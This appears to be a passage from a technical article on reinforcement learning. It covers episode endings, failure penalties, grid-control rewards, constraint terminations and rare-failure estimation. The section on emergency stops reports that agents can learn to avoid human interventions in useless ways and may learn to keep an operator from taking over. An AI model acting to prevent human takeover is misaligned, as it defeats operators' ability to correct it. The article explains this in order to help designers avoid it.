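A third option is to let the episode run past its nominal end until the remaining reward is negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward still missing after $k$ extra steps by $r_{\max}\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, it takes 459 extra steps to bring this bound below 1. On a power grid, that means simulating another day and a half, and the scenario needs data for that period.

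### How software came to separate the two endings

Environments in OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, returned a single "done" flag. A standard add-on also set this flag when time ran out, so Gym did not clearly separate termination from truncation. Pardo and colleagues had to remove the add-on and change the learning algorithm to run their experiments.

Gymnasium returns two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", which replaced a single flag between versions 0.21 and 0.26 of the interface. Farama Foundation's *Compatibility with Gym* describes converters for older environments. A converter can change the format, but it cannot recover the reason an episode ended if the old environment never reported it.

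Besides setting the flag correctly, the program must find the right state to bootstrap from. In *rl-triton*, Zehnder explains that after a truncation the next value in memory belongs to the next episode, so the programmer has to supply the correct one separately. The multi-step sum has to stop at both terminations and truncations, or errors from one episode would leak into the one before it. Only a termination sets the next state's value to zero.

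*Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, describes the same problem in simulators that show the agent only the state after the reset. It recommends storing the last state before the reset. Storing that state's estimated value instead would work for algorithms that use each step once and discard it, but when an algorithm replays old experience, the stored value goes out of date as the estimates improve.

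### Completed scenarios on a simulated grid

Grid2Op's examples still use the single flag, which is true both after a blackout and after a completed scenario. Grid2Op's *Reward* page shows that the reward function also receives a "has_error" flag. If the episode is over without an error, the agent has completed the scenario.

A learning algorithm that uses "done" directly as $d$ ignores this. After four weeks without a single overload, the agent's last target is 1, the same as if the region had blacked out. A reward for finishing could make up the difference, but with the numbers used here it would have to be 99, the future value that bootstrapping would have added.

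The error is small when averaged over a long scenario, as the formula above shows, but it may become concentrated near the end. If every scenario covers a calendar month and the observation includes the date, the agent can accidentally become time-aware, learning that a grid loses nearly all its value on the last evening of the month.

Zero is the right value for a completed scenario if the task is to survive a fixed number of steps and the agent can see how many remain, as in a competition that scores only survival to the end of the scenario. With $n$ steps to go, a safe grid then has a value of $100(1-0.99^n)$, the same as a grid that will black out after $n$ more rewards. With ten steps left, a blackout can reduce the return by at most 9.6. The agent can also ignore an overload on the final step, since the protection equipment would disconnect the line only after the scenario is over.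 Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car about to crash just beyond the finishing line. In a race with a fixed number of laps, the crash doesn't matter because it will never happen.

A real grid still has to meet demand after the last row of a scenario, and a line that is overloaded at that point is still overloaded five minutes later. An agent meant for continuous operation should therefore treat a blackout as a termination and a completed scenario as a truncation. The list of errors in Grid2Op's diagnostic data is enough to tell which of the two ended an episode.

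Bootstrapping needs a usable last observation, but RTE warns against using the one that comes with "done". A training program could instead stop one step before the end of the scenario, while the observation is still valid, and bootstrap from there.

### Emergency stops as endings

An episode can also end when a person supervising a robot presses an emergency stop because the robot is about to do something unacceptable, which is neither a clear failure nor a time limit. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied how an agent should learn from such stops when it has no other reward. Their agent starts from a prior policy learned by imitating demonstrations. It then receives −1 for each intervention and 0 otherwise, while a second term in its objective keeps it close to the prior policy.

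That second term matters because an agent can avoid being stopped in many useless ways. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. If the supervisor intervenes only when the craft descends too fast near the ground, the agent can avoid every intervention by staying away from the ground. An agent trained with an earlier method, which only avoids interventions, learned to do that, while the agent that stayed close to its prior policy learned to land.

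Pronovost and colleagues then tested the effect of termination alone. They set the reward for interventions to zero, so the agent should have kept its prior policy, but they marked each intervention as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate at landing collapsed. An agent that estimates a positive value for continuing loses all of that value at a terminal state, and in this experiment the loss outweighed the influence of the prior policy.

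One remedy changes the target at an intervention from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s')$, where $e$ is 1 if the supervisor intervened. The episode still stops, but the agent treats the stop as a truncation. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the next state is worth 100. Without an intervention, the target is 99. Treating an intervention as a truncation lowers the target to 98, a drop equal to the designer's chosen penalty of 1. Treating it as a termination lowers the target to −1, a drop of 100.

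A designer who sets a small penalty for a stop may be imposing one a hundred times larger without noticing, because ending the episode also removes the agent's future reward. The larger loss may be appropriate for a blackout, which does end service. But when a human operator takes control from a grid agent as a precaution, the grid keeps running. An agent that treats this handover as the end of all future reward may learn to do anything that keeps the operator from taking over. The experiments used simulated supervisors, so it is unclear how far this would happen with real operators.

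Truncation corrects the value estimate, but the agent still doesn't observe what would have happened after the stop. When Pronovost and colleagues added enough false alarms to interrupt 90 per cent of otherwise successful runs, their agent succeeded 91 per cent of the time. With enough to interrupt 99 per cent, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Missed interventions, which leave the episode running, lowered the success rate much less. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of them, the agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

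There is also a middle way between $d = 0$ and $d = 1$. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the usual rule for real endings, with no bootstrapping at terminal states and bootstrapping at time limits. When the agent breaks a safety limit, however, the simulation continues, and the algorithm multiplies the next state's value by a factor that shrinks with the size of the violation:

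$$\alpha = \exp\!\left(-\lambda \sum_i c_i\right)$$

The $c_i$ are the sizes of the violations, and $\lambda$, unrelated to the $\lambda$ of the multi-step sum, sets how heavily they count. If $\lambda \sum_i c_i$ is 0.1, a target of 100 becomes about 90.6. On a grid, a designer could use such a factor for a brief overload, which is dangerous but not yet a failure.

### When the learner ignores how much future is left

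A correct mask protects algorithms that add up rewards. Some newer methods learn without rewards, and the effect of a failure can disappear from their estimates. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, found this in contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to reach goals. The agent learns to distinguish states that followed an action in its own records from randomly chosen states. An action scores highly for a goal if the agent often reaches that goal after taking the action.

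To choose an example from that future, the algorithm picks a number of steps ahead, $h$, with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$, so near states come up more often than distant ones. If the robot falls after $L$ more valid states, some of these probabilities belong to states that never happened. The share that remains is

$$Z = 1 - \gamma^L,$$

which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run that fails after ten states has a survival mass of 0.096, and one that lasts 500 states has 0.993. Multiplied by 100, the first figure is the value of a grid ten steps from a blackout. The survival mass is the same quantity that termination builds into an ordinary value estimate.

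The existing method picks examples only from the states before the failure and scales their probabilities up until they again sum to 1. In the ten-state run, this multiplies each state's probability by more than ten. Because the scaling can only increase the probabilities, Li and colleagues could prove that the method never underestimates an action's value and that it overestimates the value whenever failure has removed part of the relevant future.

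They say that early in training, the agent's memory is full of short runs that ended in a fall, and the method reinforces the actions in those runs as if they had succeeded. They also say that the agent may later learn to rush to a goal and fall over as soon as it arrives.

The corrected method, Safe-CRL, restores the survival mass in two places. When it trains the network that scores actions, it weights each example by the survival mass of its run, so that short runs don't count too heavily. The scores still reflect only which goals appear in the future, not the survival mass, so a second, small network predicts the survival mass $Z$ for each action, and the agent adds $\log Z$ to the score when it chooses. If two actions lead to the same goals but have survival masses of 0.096 and 0.993, this lowers the first score by about 2.3 and leaves the second almost unchanged. The only extra information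 the method needs is whether an episode ended in failure.

Li and colleagues tested Safe-CRL on twelve simulated tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and added slippery ground to make the walking tasks harder. The table shows four of the results, each averaged over five training runs. The first number in each cell is for the uncorrected method and the second is for Safe-CRL.

| Task | Steps spent at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
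|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, large course with pitfalls | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal than the old method in all twelve tasks. It reached the goal at least once in a larger share of episodes in seven tasks, but its added caution lowered that share in the other five. With the four-legged robots, the old method often reached the goal and then fell, whereas the humanoids had barely learned to stay upright.

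Most of the gain came from adding $\log Z$ when choosing actions. In a separate test with smaller networks on the open-ground task, the humanoid spent 14 steps at the goal with the uncorrected method. Weighting the examples alone raised this to 28, adding $\log Z$ alone raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297.

The bias that Li and colleagues corrected occurs in methods that rescale the future in this way, so a grid agent that learns from rewards with a correct mask doesn't have it. Safe-CRL must still handle time limits, however, and when it trains the network that predicts survival, it counts every future beyond the limit as survived. Ten steps before the limit, about 90 per cent of the sampled futures lie beyond it, and they all count as survived even if the robot was already falling when time ran out.

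## How rewards and penalties put a price on failure

Because a terminal state is worth zero, an agent that fails loses the reward it would otherwise have gone on to collect. A designer can add to this loss with a failure penalty, a negative reward the agent receives when the system fails. An agent takes a risk if the gain exceeds the probability of failing multiplied by the total loss, which is the lost reward plus the penalty.

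### Why the sign of the step reward matters

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two very small tasks that isolate the effect of the lost reward. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early by moving to a terminal state. The tasks differ only in the reward for each step, which is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave at once.

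The tasks test imitation learning, in which the agent has demonstrations to copy but no reward function. In GAIL, a popular method, a second network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent uses that network's output as its reward. Depending on the implementation, this learned reward can be mostly positive or mostly negative. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. All three were given expert demonstrations of both tasks. If researchers test such a program only on tasks where a longer episode is better, such as keeping a robot upright, they can mistake a bias towards long episodes for skilful imitation.

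Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) make the general argument in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment but that no real computer could run, and some related agents. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no observations and can take no actions, and prove that death has the same value as an absorbing state with a reward of zero. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain, immediate death if its rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses death whenever it can.

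In a task that never ends, a designer can add the same constant to every reward without changing the agent's preferences. This doesn't hold when runs can end, because adding $c$ to every reward raises the value of an endless run by $c/(1-\gamma)$ but that of a run that stops after $n$ steps by only $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 per step, an endless run is worth 100 and a run that fails on the next step is worth 1. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the values become −100 and −1, so the agent now prefers to fail. To restore the old preference, the designer would also have to subtract 2 for each step after the ending, which comes to a terminal reward of −198.

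If a grid reward is made up only of costs, such as line losses and payments to power stations, the agent can stop the costs by causing a blackout. Grid2Op's EconomicReward avoids this by turning the cost of running the grid into a number that falls as the cost rises but stays positive until the game is over.

### How large a penalty has to be

A positive step reward makes the agent want to survive, but it does not settle how much risk the agent will take for extra reward. Suppose that safe operation pays 1 per step. The agent can also run the lines closer to their limits, which pays 1.5 per step but causes a blackout with probability $p$ at each step. On the step when the blackout happens, the agent also pays a penalty $P$. With probability $1-p$ the grid survives and the agent faces the same choice again, so the value of always taking the risk satisfies

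$$V = 1.5 - pP + \gamma(1-p)V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad V = \frac{1.5 - pP}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

Safe operation has a value of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Without a penalty, the risky policy has a higher value if its per-step failure probability $p$ is below about 0.00505, or one failure in 198 steps. With five-minute steps, this means a policy that blacks out the grid slightly less often than once every 16.5 hours on average is optimal.

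With a penalty, the safe policy wins only if

$$P > \frac{0.5}{p} - 99.$$

For $p = 0.0001$, or one blackout in about 35 days, the penalty has to exceed 4,901. The 99 in the formula is the reward the agent loses because of a blackout, so the total loss from a blackout is $P + 99$, or 5,000 at the break-even point. This equals the extra reward the agent collects in the 10,000 steps between blackouts. Deterring a rarer failure therefore takes a larger penalty. If the risky policy caused one blackout in ten years, $P$ would have to be about 526,000.

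The designer should set $P$ according to a judgement of how bad a blackout is, rather than keep raising it until the agent takes no risks. If the extra 0.5 stands for 500 euros saved in five minutes, setting $P$ to 5,000 values a blackout at 5 million euros. An operator who thinks a blackout costs 50 million euros should set $P$ to 50,000, even though 5,000 already deters the risk in the example.

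This calculation assumes that the blackout immediately follows the risky action. If the blackout comes a day (288 steps) later, the penalty keeps only 5.5 per cent of its weight, so a penalty of 4,901 counts for about 271 when the agent decides. To deter an action that brings an extra reward of 0.5 now and a one-in-10,000 chance of a blackout a day later, the penalty has to be about 90,000.

A higher discount factor reduces this problem and also increases the reward lost in a blackout. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the loss is 999 instead of 99, so without any penalty the risky policy is better only if it fails less than once in 1,998 steps, or about a week. A designer could also increase the loss by adding a constant to the reward at every step. In the original example, adding about 49.5 to both step rewards has the same effect as a penalty of 4,901.

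### Why a finite penalty can be enough

A sufficient penalty is easy to find when there are only two policies to compare. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) examines when a single penalty can rule out every unsafe policy without making the agent worse at its task.

Their analysis depends on distinguishing failed states from unviable ones. In an unviable state, the system has not failed yet, but no policy can prevent failure. A state is viable if at least one policy avoids failure forever. For an agent that can only regroup connections, the four-substation grid becomes unviable when the overloaded line from substation 1 disconnects.

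Massiani and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that every unviable state leads to failure within some maximum number of steps $T_f$, whatever the agent does. Under these assumptions, the penalty counts toward the value of every unviable state with a weight of at least $\gamma^{T_f}$, so raising the penalty lowers those values without limit. A safe policy that starts from a viable state never incurs the penalty, so its value stays the same. Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every step into an unviable state is worse than a step that keeps the system viable. The best policy is then safe and performs the task as well as any safe policy can.

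In theory, a penalty above the threshold does no harm, because it lowers only the values of states that the best policy never enters.

For systems that advance in steps, a sufficient threshold is

$$P^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

Here $R_U$ is the largest reward available in an unviable state, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the largest reward for a step that ends outside the viable states, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the smallest reward for a step that ends inside them.

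Suppose safe operation again earns a reward of 1 per step, and a doomed grid earns 1.5 per step until it blacks out. If the blackout comes within about nine hours, the threshold is below zero, because losing future reward is enough to deter the agent. If the doomed grid can last a day, the threshold is about 764. It rises to about 16,350 for two days and to a 37-digit number for a whole four-week scenario. The theorem guarantees that the threshold is finite, but a short-sighted agent facing a slow failure may need a penalty too large for any learning program to use.

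The penalty needed also depends on the step rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with $\gamma = 0.6$. When they rewarded only the correct orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded any state near the right altitude, regardless of speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still collect reward as it passed through. A reward that deducted for high speed and thruster use raised the required penalty to 136, because it made some viable states look worse than unviable ones. Many grid rewards could have the same fault as the altitude reward, because a grid may be cheap to run in the hours before an unavoidable blackout.

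If one unviable state leads to another, they advise penalising the earlier one. In a cascading power failure, that would mean penalising the point where the blackout becomes inevitable, several steps before it happens. That point is hard to find because designers rarely know exactly which states are viable.

### When chance can cause a failure

The proof covers only deterministic systems, and a grid is stochastic because its lines can fail at random. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to also hold for stochastic systems if there are states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to make the agent worse at its task.

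A transmission grid is probably in this second position. Even a grid that obeys the n-1 rule will black out if enough lines fail at once, so every policy sometimes incurs the penalty, and raising the penalty keeps changing which policy is best. If the penalty is very high, for example, the agent might pay power stations to change their output all day to guard against a very unlikely combination of faults. There is no threshold above which the size of the penalty stops mattering, so the designer still has to work out what a blackout costs.

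If the designer specifies how much risk is acceptable and lets the algorithm find the matching penalty, there may be no penalty that reliably produces that level of risk. *Safe Value Functions* gives a small example. The agent can stay where it is for no reward, or collect a reward of 1 and then fail, and the task allows it to choose failure with a probability of at most 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a penalty of $P$, choosing failure with probability $\theta$ has a value proportional to $\theta(1 - 0.1P)$. If $P$ is below 10, the agent does best by always failing, and if $P$ is above 10, by never failing. At exactly 10, all choices are equally good, including certain failure, so no penalty makes the permitted 0.1 the only best choice.

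The same happens in the grid example. The agent always runs the lines close to their limits when $P$ is below 4,901 and never does when $P$ is above it. An operator could not adjust $P$ to make the agent take the risk on one day in ten.

### What large penalties do to learning

Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend using the smallest sufficient penalty.

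The grid example shows how this could happen. With $P = 4{,}901$ and $p = 0.0001$, the two policies are equally good. When the agent takes the risk, the target for its estimate is about 100.5 if the grid survives and about −4,900 if it fails. If the agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way to each target, a single blackout lowers the estimate from 100 to −400. Recovering takes about 60 ordinary updates, but the agent may never make them, because it has no reason to retry an action it values at −400. Before its first blackout, the agent slightly overvalues the risky action, and since failures are rare, this period can be long.

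A neural network adds another difficulty because it uses the same parameters for all states, so a large correction to one state's estimated value can shift the estimates for states unrelated to the failure. The theorem then no longer applies, because it assumes that the values of viable states are independent of the values of unviable ones. Massiani and colleagues say it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for an agent with a neural network.

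Penalties can still work well in practice. The same paper cites a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty-based methods satisfied the safety constraints and outperformed some algorithms designed specifically for constraints. The objection is mainly to setting an enormous penalty as a precaution.

### The prices in actual grid rewards

Designers of grid agents have priced failure in very different ways:

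| Design | Ordinary step | Game over |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | +1 | −1 |
| Line margins | Sum of the spare capacity on all lines | −100 |
| Energy efficiency | Demand served relative to power generated | −1 |
| Duration | 0 | Share of the scenario completed |
| Alert | 0, except after an attack on a line | −10, 0 or +2 |
| Weighted sum | Survival, overload and cost terms | No separate term |

In *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading*, Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with the binary reward, then the default in pypownet. After 5,000 training episodes, the agent could not keep a 14-substation grid running for more than 50 steps, or about four hours. They partly attributed this to the reward, which is the same for a lightly loaded grid and for one about to collapse. There were other possible causes,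 since half of the agent's 312 actions duplicated the other half, and many of the 438 numbers in its observation were redundant or badly scaled.

The discount factor may have contributed as well. The later agents used 0.95, and if the first one did too, an endless run had a discounted return of 20. An immediate blackout would have lowered that return by 21, but a blackout 50 steps ahead would have lowered it by only about 1.6.

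The replacement reward adds up a margin for every line. If $x$ is the flow on a line divided by its limit, the margin is

$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 0.95 - x & \text{if } x \le 0.95,\\ \alpha\,(0.95 - x) & \text{if } x > 0.95,\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is at least 1 and sets how heavily overloads count. A game over gives −100. The agent now loses reward as soon as a line fills up, well before anything disconnects.

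The −100 is often the smaller part of what the agent loses in a blackout. If all 20 lines stay at half their limit, the agent receives 9 per step and an endless run is worth 180, so it loses 280 in a blackout. If the lines stay at 90 per cent, it receives only 1 per step and loses 120. The agent therefore loses less on a heavily loaded grid, where a blackout is most likely. If the margins added up to less than −5 per step for a long time, the agent would even do better to take the −100. With $\alpha = 1$, this is unlikely because it would require an average loading of more than 120 per cent across all lines.

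With the new reward, fewer actions and a smaller observation, the agent survived more than 200 steps in a few scenarios, but in most it still failed after about 100. It improved much more when Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues also trained it in stages. At first, overloaded lines never disconnected, so an overload reduced the agent's reward but didn't end the episode. The researchers then introduced the usual protection rules step by step and raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 and then to 10. The resulting agent completed 120 of 150 test weeks, while an agent trained with the same reward but without stages completed only a few. Because the researchers changed the reward together with the actions and the observation, it is unclear how much the reward alone contributed.

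van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*, trained their agents on energy efficiency, which falls when congested lines waste power as heat. For one learning algorithm, they used a discount factor of 0.95 with a single agent and 0.996 with several cooperating agents, after tuning the settings of the latter. For a reward of 1 per decision and −1 at game over, this change raises the price of an immediate failure from 21 to 251. Researchers usually treat the discount factor as a technical setting, but tuning it also changes how much the agent will risk.

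The duration reward in Grid2Op is suitable for scoring agents, or for algorithms that do not discount, but not for an ordinary discounted learner. The agent receives nothing until the episode ends, and then receives the number of steps it survived divided by the length of the scenario. After surviving $t$ steps, it can end the episode now for a reward proportional to $t$, or wait one more step for a reward whose discounted value is proportional to $\gamma(t+1)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting stops being worthwhile after 99 steps, so an agent that has kept the grid running for a little over eight hours would do best to black it out immediately.

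Grid2Op's alert reward is meant to teach the agent to warn human operators when it may not be able to cope with the loss of a line. If the grid survives for 12 steps after an attack by the simulated opponent, the agent receives +1 if it had given no alert and −1 if it had. If the grid blacks out within that time, the agent receives −10 without an alert and +2 with one. If the agent estimates that an attack would cause a blackout with probability $q$, its expected reward is $3q - 1$ with an alert and $1 - 11q$ without one, so it should give the alert when $q$ is above one in seven.

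The alert reward is sensible for warnings but poor for operating the grid. Once the agent has given an alert and an attack has followed, it receives +2 for a blackout and −1 for survival. Rewards are otherwise rare, so the future rewards lost in a blackout don't offset this difference. A blackout without a recent attack has no penalty. A designer would have to combine the alert reward with another that makes survival worthwhile, and Grid2Op can add several rewards together.

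Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that they designed with grid operators, use a weighted sum:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}.$$

The survival term lies between 0 and 1, the overload term between −1 and 1, and the cost term between −1 and 0. The formula has no separate penalty for a game over, so an agent that fails loses only the discounted sum of the rewards it would have received from these terms. Whether that sum is positive depends on the weights. If all three weights are 1, a step with the worst possible overload and cost terms totals −1 at best, and an agent that expected many such steps would gain from a blackout.

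The benchmark also has versions with explicit safety constraints. Algorithms for these usually attach a penalty to each constraint and adjust its size during training, so the designer sets a limit on violations instead of choosing $P$. But these methods are often unstable and sensitive to their settings.

### Learning hidden costs from terminations

Sometimes the designer cannot write down the price of failure because somebody else decides when to stop the agent. A passenger may take over from a self-driving car after several uncomfortable manoeuvres, without ever saying which ones were the problem. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this situation as a Termination Markov Decision Process, or TerMDP. Each action adds a hidden cost $c$ to a running total, and the observer ends the episode at step $h$ with probability

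$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(b - \sum_{t=1}^{h} c_t\right)}.$$

The number $b$ sets how much cost the observer tolerates. With $b = 5$, the probability of a stop at each step is 0.7 per cent if the agent has done nothing wrong, 12 per cent if its total cost is 3, and 50 per cent if its total cost is 5. The action just before a stop may be harmless, because the observer reacts to the total cost.

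The agent observes only whether the episode continues, but it learns from every step, including those at which the observer does nothing. It estimates the costs by finding the values that make the observed pattern of stops most likely. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated cost of an action in a given state shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.

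Their practical method, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid an action merely because it knows little about it. The agent adds the estimated total cost to its observation and replaces the fixed discount factor with the probability of surviving the step, $1-\rho_h$. In the example above, this factor falls from 0.993 to 0.88 and then to 0.5 as the total cost rises. The agent therefore values the future less when a stop is likely.

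Tennenholtz and colleagues compared TermPG with a standard learner and with the same learner plus a fixed penalty for each termination. In a driving game where the hidden cost came from collecting coins, the standard learner scored 5.3, the fixed penalty raised this to 5.9, and TermPG scored 8.7. For another version of the game, five people marked when they would have stopped the car, and a model trained on their 512 stops simulated the passenger. The scores, in the same order, were 4.9, 7.4 and 8.3. In a version of Breakout, the fixed penalty lowered the score from 1.4 to 0.5, while TermPG scored 8.2. Without the changing discount factor, TermPG also scored only 0.5 there, so knowing the costs helped little unless the value estimates included them.

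For a grid, the closest case is a human operator who takes control after several doubtful switching actions. The method would probably need many such takeovers, because its error bound gets worse when the probability of a stop is close to 0 or 1. With a competent grid agent, that probability should be close to 0 nearly all the time.

### Using constraints as terminations

A designer who does know the limits, such as those on a line or a motor, can enforce them by ending the episode, and with it the agent's future reward, whenever the agent breaks one. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) shows that this converts a constrained problem into an ordinary one with the same best policy and value function. The paper also identifies a weakness in this method, since an agent whose episodes keep ending early sees only a limited range of states.

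The conversion works only if the future rewards lost when the episode ends are valuable enough. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) point out in *CaT* that a designer can ensure this by adding a large enough constant to every reward, like the 49.5 added per step in the grid example.

They also found that strict termination does not scale to a complicated robot. Their four-legged robot had more than 60 constraints, covering motor torques, joint speeds, collisions and the style of its walk. At the start of training it always broke at least one of them, so every step ended its future reward and it had nothing to learn from. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, makes the loss partial. It calculates a termination probability

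$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\!\left(\frac{c_i^{+}}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\right),$$

where $c_i^{+}$ is the size of the violation of constraint $i$, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability that the designer allows for that constraint. The algorithm multiplies the current reward by $1-\delta$ and uses $\delta$ in place of the 0 or 1 that normally marks an ending in the update target. The simulated robot keeps walking, so it can learn to recover from a violation.

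Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 1 unit when the largest recent violation is 4, and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. Then $\delta$ is about 0.06, and a future reward of 100 falls by about 6. Once the robot has improved and its largest violations are only 1 unit, the same excess gives a $\delta$ of 0.25, and the reward falls by 25. The penalty for a given excess therefore rises automatically as the largest violations shrink. The designer also raises $p_i^{\max}$ for most constraints from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, and keeps it at 1 for collisions and hard impacts. The method assumes that rewards are not negative, because reducing negative future rewards would encourage violations.

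On flat ground in simulation, Constraints as Terminations earned a reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 593 and 8 per cent for a more complicated constrained learning algorithm. Strict termination earned no reward, and neither did Constraints as Terminations with every $p_i^{\max}$ set to 1.

Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested the trained policies on a real robot that had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform, with 40 attempts at each obstacle. The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. On the stairs it had to climb sideways, however, it often stood still and succeeded in only 42.5 per cent of attempts. In another version, the researchers made following the commanded speed a constraint as well, so that standing still also reduced the robot's future reward. Success rose to 85 per cent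 on the sideways stairs and 91 per cent overall, but the robot exceeded the torque limit more often, 1.7 per cent of the time.

Later work has kept the idea of a partial loss, as in the exponential factor of the 2026 paper on stochastic decision horizons. Like the untrained robot, an untrained grid agent soon overloads something. The staged training on the 14-substation grid handled this similarly, by tolerating overloads at first and enforcing the limits later.

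## Why rare failures are hard to learn from, and how training can produce more of them

An untrained grid agent fails so often that it has plenty of blackouts to learn from. They become scarce as it improves. Suppose an agent has become good enough to lose only one episode in 10,000. If it trains on another 10,000 episodes, the chance that it sees no failure at all is

$$(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

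After 20,000 episodes, the chance is still 14 per cent. That many week-long episodes come to about 40 million steps, as many as Zetto and colleagues used for their whole training run.

Estimating how often the agent fails takes far more episodes than seeing it fail once. If the agent fails in each episode with a small probability $p$, it fails about $pN$ times in $N$ episodes, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{pN}$. Estimating $p$ to within 10 per cent (one standard error) therefore takes about 100 failures, or about a million episodes when $p = 10^{-4}$.

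*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell roughly once in 110,000. Even a test as long as the training would have had a 6.5 per cent chance of missing every fall. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never fell in random testing, so the test could not rank those 36. The true failure rate also went up and down as training continued, and the last version was not reliably the safest. Uesato and colleagues attributed this to the same scarcity, because the algorithm saw too few falls to learn how to prevent them.

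### Why one rare, expensive failure makes value estimates unreliable

Suppose a blackout lowers an episode's return by 5,000, counting both the penalty and the lost reward, and happens in one episode out of 10,000. Blackouts then lower the average return by 0.5 per episode, but the whole reduction comes from a few episodes, and almost all the others are unaffected.

An agent that averages over 10,000 episodes will see no blackouts 37 per cent of the time and estimate the cost at 0. Another 37 per cent of the time, it will see exactly one and correctly estimate the cost at 0.5. Otherwise it will see two or more and estimate the cost at 1 or higher. If the risky policy earns an extra reward of 0.7 per episode, the agent will accept the risk in the first two cases and refuse it in the third, even though the grid is the same in all three.

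In general, if a failure has probability $p$ and costs $L$, the average cost is $c = pL$ and the variance of a single episode's cost is

$$p(1-p)L^2 \approx cL.$$

A failure that is ten times rarer but causes ten times the loss has the same average loss but ten times the variance, so the agent needs ten times as many episodes to estimate it equally well. In the example, the standard deviation is 50, a hundred times the average the agent is trying to learn. Raising the failure penalty makes this worse, and so does a large real-world loss. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which a single crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least that far before it had good reason to believe the car was worth deploying.

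### Making failures frequent and weighting them down

Importance sampling, a standard technique in statistics, can estimate the rate of a rare failure from fewer episodes. Suppose that a storm hits a certain line in one episode out of 10,000, that every such storm causes a blackout, and that the designer knows the storm rate from weather records. The designer raises this rate in the simulator to 10 per cent and runs 900 episodes, of which about 90 end in a blackout. Storms are now a thousand times too frequent, so each blackout gets a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$. The 90 weighted blackouts add up to 0.09, and dividing by 900 episodes gives 0.0001, the true blackout rate. The count of 90 has a standard error of 9, or 10 per cent. Without importance sampling, the same precision would take about a million episodes.

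Written as a formula, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

where $x_i$ stands for the conditions in episode $i$, $p(x_i)$ is their true probability, $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the altered simulator, and $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise. With the return in place of $c_i$, the same formula estimates a value.

The designer needs to know only how often the causes of failure occur, not how often the agent fails. In a more realistic example, the agent would survive some of the storms, and the method would measure how many.

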